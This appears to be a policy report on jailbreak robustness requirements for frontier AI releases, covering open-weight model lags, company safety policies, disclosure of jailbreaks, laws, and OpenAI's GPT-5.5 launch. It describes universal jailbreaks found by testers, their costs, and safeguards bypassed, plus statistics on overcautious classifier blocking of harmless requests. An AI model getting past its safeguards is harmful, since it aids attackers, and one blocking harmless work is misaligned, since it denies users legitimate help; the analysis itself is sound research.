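Most opponents of a robustness requirement accept that jailbreaks can do harm. They argue that withholding models would prevent little of that harm, or would do more damage than the jailbreaks.

### An indefinite moratorium

If nobody can build a useful model that resists every jailbreak, a company that must do so before release will never release one. CNAS considers such weaknesses fundamental to machine learning. 0DIN, a bug-bounty firm, expects robustness to keep improving but says it "never reaches impossible".

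The campaign group PauseAI wants companies to stop training the most powerful general-purpose models until they know how to make them safe. A ban on release would be a poor way to achieve that, because companies could keep training such models and using them internally. Supporters of a pause also have to show that it is worth giving up the benefits of new models, and the persistence of jailbreaks isn't enough to show that.

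The moratorium argument is a good reason to reject bar A. It also counts against bar B, no known universal jailbreak, if the tester is as skilled as UK AISI, which has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It doesn't apply to the other three bars, because a company can act to meet them. For bar C, it can make jailbreaks harder to find, as companies did when they raised the time UK AISI needed from ten minutes to seven hours. For bar D, it can block or restrict the dangerous capability. A model passes bar E automatically if it adds no risk beyond that of what people can already use.

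A regulator could still set one of these thresholds so high that it stopped releases for years. A minimum attack cost of $10 million might do that today. But a company could measure its progress towards that figure, and the regulator could lower it if the drawbacks of waiting proved too great.

### Rivals and open-weight models

Withholding one model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another. How often attackers have that alternative depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones.

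Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

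The gap in cybersecurity is probably longer. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, just below the 162 of GPT-5.5, which dates from April. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

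Government testers found shorter lags for the previous version, GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it and another Chinese model four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

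Attackers who use these models need little or no jailbreaking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but its results are consistent with SaferAI's.

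In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to run open-weight models privately and use them to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren thinks the agencies believe governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands, and agrees with them that organisations must prepare for attacks instead.

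These points are a strong reason not to withhold a model that only matches GLM-5.3, but a much weaker reason to release one that is much more capable. Attackers could not download a substitute for GPT-6 Astra in October, and would probably have to wait months for one. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

Rivals may also respond to each other's caution. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The delay was short, but it shows that at least one open-weight developer does not treat immediate release as inevitable.

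### A baseline that moves

Bar E makes a model's release depend on what other models are available. A model that scored 171 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with safeguards that anyone could bypass, would have failed bar E in October 2026, because the best open-weight model scored 160.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scores 171, on 3 September. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will reach that score in March or April 2027, and Astra will then pass Bar E. Its safeguards will be no better, and it will be just as useful to attackers, except against systems that defenders have strengthened in the meantime. Bar E therefore delays models by about half a year but doesn't limit how dangerous they can become.

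Developers can also shorten one another's wait by each releasing a model slightly more capable than the last, which Ziosi and colleagues call the "boiling frog" problem. If each release could score two points above the best model attackers already had, six releases would raise the best score available to attackers from 160 to 172, higher than any model had scored by October.

Bar D avoids this problem because its limit stays the same whatever rivals do. But if open-weight models alone already exceed the limit, withholding another model won't bring the risk back below it. A regulator would then need to ask how much harm each release would add now and how much sooner it would lead others to release something equally dangerous.

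### Defenders and attackers

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it argued that broad access would make people safer. In its tests, the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders therefore had a chance to repair their systems first, though the company warned that this advantage might shrink as models get better at attacking.

Defenders have some lasting advantages too. They often have a program's full source code and can test it openly. If they repair a flaw in a web browser, one update can protect millions of people. An attacker who finds the same flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, reach a victim and avoid detection.

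During the suspension of Fable 5, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued for access in an open letter. They included Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* quotes their warning that it is dangerous to take the best capabilities from defenders while adversaries are "rapidly advancing". Moussouris argues that defenders need to be able to ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and write a test to check the repair. Defenders could not use a model for any of these tasks if it were withheld from everyone.

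The best evidence that defenders benefit from access comes from a limited release rather than a general one. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits without human help. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. They had a head start of about five months before an open-weight model offered similar abilities. General release would have given more defenders access, but it would also have given attackers more chances to jailbreak the model during those months.

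Finding a software flaw protects people only once they install the fix. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) tested what an attacker could do during that delay. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find and fix flaws faster may therefore also give attackers more leads, unless updates reach users faster too.

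The events of autumn 2026 are consistent with both sides of the argument. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. When Lambert made that claim, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little sign of new damage. Then came a rush of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still expects incidents to become more frequent rather than different in kind, but now doubts that "fine" describes the expensive repairs ahead.

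A rise in reported flaws can mean either that defenders are finding and fixing them or that attackers are about to use them. Figures on how many organisations were broken into, and how quickly others installed the fixes, would be more informative. Until someone collects those figures, the evidence favours giving defenders a strong model first over withholding it from everyone or releasing it to everyone at once.

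### Whether biology is different

The defender's advantage is weaker in biology than in software, where a company can release a patch. A vaccine must pass trials, factories must produce it, and health workers must give it to people one at a time. Even if a model helped vaccine designers as much as it helped an attacker making a pathogen, the attacker could finish first.

Attack and defence skills also overlap less in biology than in software. Someone can learn how to make a virus spread more easily without learning how to treat the disease. Biologists need help with vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance, and a model that refuses everything to do with viruses would slow that work. This is a reason to give known researchers access, but it doesn't show that giving everyone access would make people safer.

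The availability of other models matters in biology too. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models on both biological tasks and hacking. But a delay of a few months could still be valuable if an attack might kill many people, and developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. Withholding a biological capability can therefore be justified even when withholding a hacking capability is not.

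### The cost of overcautious blocking

Strict safeguards have drawbacks even when a company releases a model. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that the stricter safeguards could hinder harmless users, and let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

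Most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest (these figures are invented). It would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

Having to retry a request on a weaker model delays a student's homework by a minute, but it could do much more harm to a hospital's security team during a break-in.

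Withholding the whole model does even more harm, because people also lose abilities that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, adjusted for answer length. If OpenAI had withheld the new model because of a hacking jailbreak, doctors would have had to keep using the weaker one. Stricter blocking of hacking requests avoids that loss, as long as the blocks work well enough.

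### Penalties and the search for jailbreaks

A penalty for having a known jailbreak can discourage people from looking for them. Suppose two companies release models that are equally easy to jailbreak. One pays skilled testers and reports all ten universal jailbreaks they find. The other doesn't look for any. Under bar B, a regulator that relied on these reports would suspend the first company's model and leave the second company's on sale.

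An outside researcher who finds a universal jailbreak might keep quiet if reporting it could take the model away from every customer. The company would then have no chance to fix it, and a criminal could find the same technique later.

Public jailbreaks are also a poor sample of those that exist. 0DIN says it had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 when another researcher's jailbreak made headlines and helped get the model suspended. It expected more to surface once people could use the model again. Finding jailbreaks is 0DIN's business, so it has an interest in saying they are common, but UK AISI's record supports the general point. A regulator that reacts only to jailbreaks in the news may miss weaker models that attract less attention.

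The system for reporting jailbreaks was already poor. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they had such programmes. Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products.

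In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, told several companies about a universal jailbreak. Futurism reports that some didn't reply, while others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug-bounty programmes.

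A company that accepts jailbreak reports may still not want to record how serious they are, because it usually grades them itself and a high grade would undermine its claims about its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that written records of a model's risks could help people sue the developer for negligence. The confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model.

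Fear of bans can't explain all of this, because SpaceXAI ignored Barton-Cooper's report eight months before the US government acted against Fable 5. Anthropic opened its channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks after that action, so government pressure can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it. The effect depends on which behaviour the government punishes. It could penalise companies that refuse to test, hide what they find or leave serious jailbreaks unfixed, and protect those that report promptly.

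Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and publish how long repairs took. Computer security already has a similar system. Since 1988 a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies and given them time to make repairs before the details become public. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that coordination centre, but the tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

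Bar C can reward companies for testing their models, provided that they bear the burden of proof and someone independent checks their testing. A company that has to show that jailbreaking its model would cost at least $30,000 can't pass by refusing to look for jailbreaks, because only a long, unsuccessful search can support that claim. A very dangerous jailbreak might still justify restricting a model immediately, even if its finder reported it in good faith. Reserving immediate restrictions for the worst cases would give researchers less reason to keep ordinary jailbreaks to themselves.

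### Learning from deployment

Companies often say that safeguards improve only through real use. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for starting with strict safeguards and adjusting them as it learns how people use the model. Users do things that testers never think of, and a classifier that works well in a laboratory may block a common, harmless programming task.

A company can learn some of this before release. OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol by having it rewrite the final answer in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, then used an automated grader to count the answers that broke its rules. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the new model's answers would violate the harassment policy. Estimates made the same way for GPT-5.5 typically differed from that model's actual record by a factor of about 1.2.

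A company could use the same method to count how many harmless requests a new classifier would block. But the simulation can't show how attackers would adapt, because the old conversations don't include reactions to the new model. It also covered only text conversations from users who had let OpenAI use their data, and someone planning a crime may well have refused.

A limited release to vetted security firms can show whether the model helps them, which blocks interfere with their work and whether it has abilities that the company's tests missed. It is less likely to reveal what criminals would try. If one user in a million would invent a serious new attack, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and vetting would probably lower that chance.

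To learn about attackers without releasing a model, a company has to pay people to imitate them or automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. UK AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round of their tests, which suggests that automated searches don't yet replace skilled people.

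A company will probably always learn something from general release that these methods miss. That is a reason to expand access in stages once the known risks are low enough, with time between stages to repair the safeguards. This reasoning applies only to hosted models, because a company can't use what it learns to improve copies that people have already downloaded.

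## What AI companies' safety policies require

Most leading AI companies already have written rules about when to hold back a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By 2025 twelve developers had published one. None of the main policies requires bar A, a model that nobody can jailbreak. Most come closest to bar D, a limit on residual risk, but let the company set the limit and decide whether its model meets it.

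### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that made the risk acceptable.

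Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. For a model open to the public, the company had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to be able to "consistently" extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Because of the word "consistently", a model with a universal jailbreak would fail, but one with only narrow jailbreaks could pass. The standard was therefore close to bar B, with a comparison like the one in bar E.

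Even so, Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks. Its October 2024 plan for ASL-3 included a procedure for detecting new ones after release and quickly retraining the classifiers against them.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from many people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That made it even more important for the classifiers to resist jailbreaks.

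In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. It cited a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

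This argument is stronger against pausing training than against delaying a release. A company that delays releasing a finished model until its classifiers improve can still study that model and train the next one. It loses revenue that would fund research, but it doesn't immediately fall behind. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise about general release and dropped only its promise about training.

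Critics see the change as a broken promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind and pausing is expensive, which is when a promise to pause is most valuable. Anthropic replies that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which it spelled out in an April 2026 revision.

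Anthropic used that freedom in November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, rather than to prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, though one day's trading is little evidence of how many customers a company might lose by waiting.

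Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, but he rejects a complete halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Such a law would apply to every developer a rule close to the one Anthropic used to apply to itself. The proposal is consistent with the company's argument about collective action, but it does not address what Anthropic should do until such a law exists.

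### Anthropic's two standards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Two of its thresholds concern misuse.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", with red-teaming, bug bounties and exemptions for trusted users | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, with safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" |
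| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more | Protections at least as strong as those above, covering more uses | The same argument for stronger attackers, so that even well-funded teams "would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models" |

The industry recommendations amount to bar D, with resistance to jailbreaks as part of the evidence. Anthropic expects to meet the first recommendation continuously but will not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

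Its own plan sets a different kind of standard, based on comparison with classifiers the company built in early 2025. Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of those classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so the comparison is meaningful. But attackers have improved since then. A classifier that blocked everything the 2025 attackers tried, but nothing newer, would arguably meet the standard while protecting people less each year.

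The gap is larger in the second row. Anthropic recommends that all developers make stronger models harder to jailbreak, but the minimum it sets for itself stays at the ASL-3 level, so the expected harm could grow as its models become more capable. Anthropic may well do more than this minimum, but its policy does not require it to.

Neither threshold covers hacking. The nearest provision applies to models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers show these models don't make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The alleged jailbreak that led the government to shut down Fable 5 concerned software flaws, so the policy had no specific standard for judging how serious it was.

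Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company doesn't write a report for every new model, but it must separately analyze a public model that is significantly more capable.

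The two executives can also argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must report its risk as if bar D applied, but may go ahead on bar E's reasoning with this extra approval. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of a report, but the policy gives them no veto.

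Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it distinguishes from hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Finding more jailbreaks lets the company fix more of them, but the goal doesn't specify how few should remain.

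### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and in cybersecurity if it can remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish.

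OpenAI's framework requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the higher level, Critical, the safeguards must also meet this standard during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level.

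OpenAI's framework sets bar D without a number. If one adviser estimated that a model's safeguards leave a 1% chance of severe harm per year, and another estimated 0.01%, OpenAI could accept either figure as sufficient, or neither. It could also accept the lower estimate on thin evidence, since the framework does not specify how confident the company must be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient in practice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

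OpenAI's framework describes the kinds of claim that can support a decision. The company can argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. A model that testers can jailbreak might therefore still qualify if the company can detect and ban attackers quickly. This is sensible, because safeguards should be judged by the harm that gets past all of them combined, but it also means that no particular test result has to stop a release.

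OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

The previous version looked stricter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". However, the company rated that risk after taking safeguards into account, so it still had to judge how much they helped. Some experts praised the new version's clearer categories of risk, while others had concerns about the change.

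In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was again revising its safety framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing threshold to classify Astra.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of the levels for misuse if it could help attackers with weapons or cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must review and approve a written safety case before Google can deploy such a model broadly.

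That gives Google's rule a definite checkpoint, at which someone has to approve a document. The standard is still an acceptable level of risk, or bar D, and Google's own staff judge whether it is met. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

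### Four shorter policies

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also published policies by 2025. The table gives their main rules on misuse as they stood that year.

| Company | What triggers the rule | What the company must do | Nearest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A model significantly helps with a catastrophic attack ("high"), or uniquely enables one ("critical") | For high, withhold release until the risk is moderate; for critical, stop development | D, with a comparison from E |
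| xAI | Questions about biological and chemical weapons that the model should refuse | Keep the share it answers below one in 20 | None |
| Microsoft | High or critical risk from weapons, hacking or autonomous AI | Reduce the remaining risk before release, and pause if that proves impossible | D |
| Amazon | Expert-level help that would let a non-expert reliably make a weapon of mass destruction, or comparable help with hacking | Withhold release until appropriate safeguards are in place | D |

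xAI, now SpaceXAI, was the only one of the four to set a clear number for its safeguards. But a model that answered one restricted question in 25 would pass, even if a user could get the other 24 answered by trying a public jailbreak. Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" has the opposite weakness, since it could describe almost any level of protection.

### When a rival releases first

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would do so only after confirming that the overall danger had changed and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

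The last condition gives little protection by itself. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each. If a rival released a dangerous model as weakly defended as that, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards until a jailbreak cost $100 instead of $50,000 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

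Anthropic's clauses on competitors mostly describe when it would hold back, not when it could relax. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must at least match their protections, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay anything.

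Those commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply then, because one depends on Anthropic being clearly ahead and the other on its rivals being careful.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the clauses further, because it covers only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have no duty under these clauses to delay the release of a model below that threshold, even if the model were exceptionally useful to someone building a biological weapon. The policy does say the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

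According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google says in its framework that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. This supports common rules, but it is not a reason for any company to weaken its own safeguards.

### From test results to a claim about risk

"Sufficiently minimize" becomes easier to judge if a company has to show its reasoning in a safety case, which connects test results to a claim about harm. A simplified version of Clymer and colleagues' method, with invented figures, might run as follows:

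1. Expert testers need an average of 20 hours to get each dangerous answer, and have found only narrow jailbreaks.
2. A weapons project needs 40 such answers, so an attacker must spend about 800 hours on jailbreaking. Novices are less skilled than the testers and would take at least as long.
3. About 200 novices a year would try, and one in 100 would persist for 800 hours. That leaves two people.
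4. The model's help raises each one's chance of a successful attack by one in 1,000, so the release adds 0.002 attacks a year.
5. Each attack would kill 1,000 people on average, so the release adds two expected deaths a year. If the limit is ten, the model passes.

The tests directly support only the first step, so a reviewer could accept all the results and still reject the conclusion. The second step depends on experts' knowledge of how people make weapons, and the rest require forecasts about attackers whom nobody has observed.

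An attacker who found a universal jailbreak in 20 hours could use it for all 40 answers. If half the novices would persist for 20 hours, 100 people a year would get the model's help instead of two, and expected deaths would rise to 100.

The company might still be able to defend the release if it could find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. While one worked, the model would add 100 expected deaths a year instead of two, or nearly two more each week. The yearly total would stay below ten if universal jailbreaks worked for no more than about four weeks a year. The safety case would then need evidence about how hard these jailbreaks are to find and how quickly the company detects and fixes them. It would also need to account for attackers who save what they learn before the fix.

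A company can use this kind of argument to find which improvement would help most. With these figures, preventing universal jailbreaks or fixing them sooner would help far more than making each narrow jailbreak slightly harder.

Companies have so far adopted safety cases unevenly. Google requires a safety case before broad release, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Its guidelines deal mainly with models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. A safety case for misuse has the added difficulty of predicting what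 people will do.

### What the law adds

Company safety policies are voluntary, but according to GovAI they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that has led to no harm would not normally count as an incident. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use the law to block a release on the grounds that a model's safeguards are too weak.

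SB 53 requires companies to keep their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer could be fined for missing a strict standard it had published, but might avoid a fine by publishing a vague one. Companies can also put their legal commitments in a document separate from their safety policies. Anthropic says it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

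New York came closer to requiring robustness. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model with a dangerous capability and a universal jailbreak that takes little effort might well have fallen under that ban. But the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with duties closer to California's, mainly publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

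The EU's rules are the strongest of the three. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example. They also agree to go ahead with development, release or use only if they find the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to the public) acceptable. Otherwise, they must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

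This is another version of bar D, and companies largely write their own criteria for what is acceptable, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. These powers come from the Act, so they also apply to companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which refused to sign it in 2025.

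The Commission could therefore use a serious jailbreak as grounds for taking a model off the market. It would first have to decide what "sufficiently robust" means, since neither the code nor the companies' policies give a figure. The US government had no comparable statute to rely on when it acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, although an executive order that month addressed frontier models.

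## OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI released three flagship models, each better at hacking than the last. Testers found jailbreaks in all three before launch. Each time, OpenAI concluded that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm, which is the test in its Preparedness Framework. For the first two models, that conclusion rested partly on limits to what they could do even when jailbroken. GPT-6 Astra lacked those limits, so the case for releasing it depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

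### What OpenAI wants to prevent

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they currently lack. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 concentrated on three kinds of cyberattack that the company considered catastrophic: breaking into the systems that control industrial machinery, exploiting a flaw in widely used software so that an attack spreads by itself, and stealing billions of dollars from international banks. OpenAI thinks that mid-ranking states, terrorists and criminal gangs lack the skills, staff, hardware or money to do these things without getting caught. The safeguards are meant to stop the model from supplying what these groups lack.

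OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because without one, an attacker would need many narrow jailbreaks to carry out a long attack. Similarly, it reasons that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help fixing problems, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow them down even if one dangerous answer got through.

OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. But if criminals used a jailbroken model for, say, 1,000 thefts of $1 million each, they would steal $1 billion, far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. A model can therefore pass OpenAI's version of bar D, the limit on residual risk, and still help with a lot of ordinary crime.

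### GPT-5.5 and the unchecked fix

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received for testing had a configuration fault. OpenAI's account gives no reason for launching before UK AISI could test a corrected version.

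OpenAI did have other evidence. It had hired outside red-teamers to attack the hacking safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they found that OpenAI had verified. In biology, experts could get the model itself to give dangerous answers, but a classifier caught the most serious cases. These results show that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks from its own testing campaigns, but they don't show that it had fixed the institute's jailbreak, and they provide little evidence about new ones.

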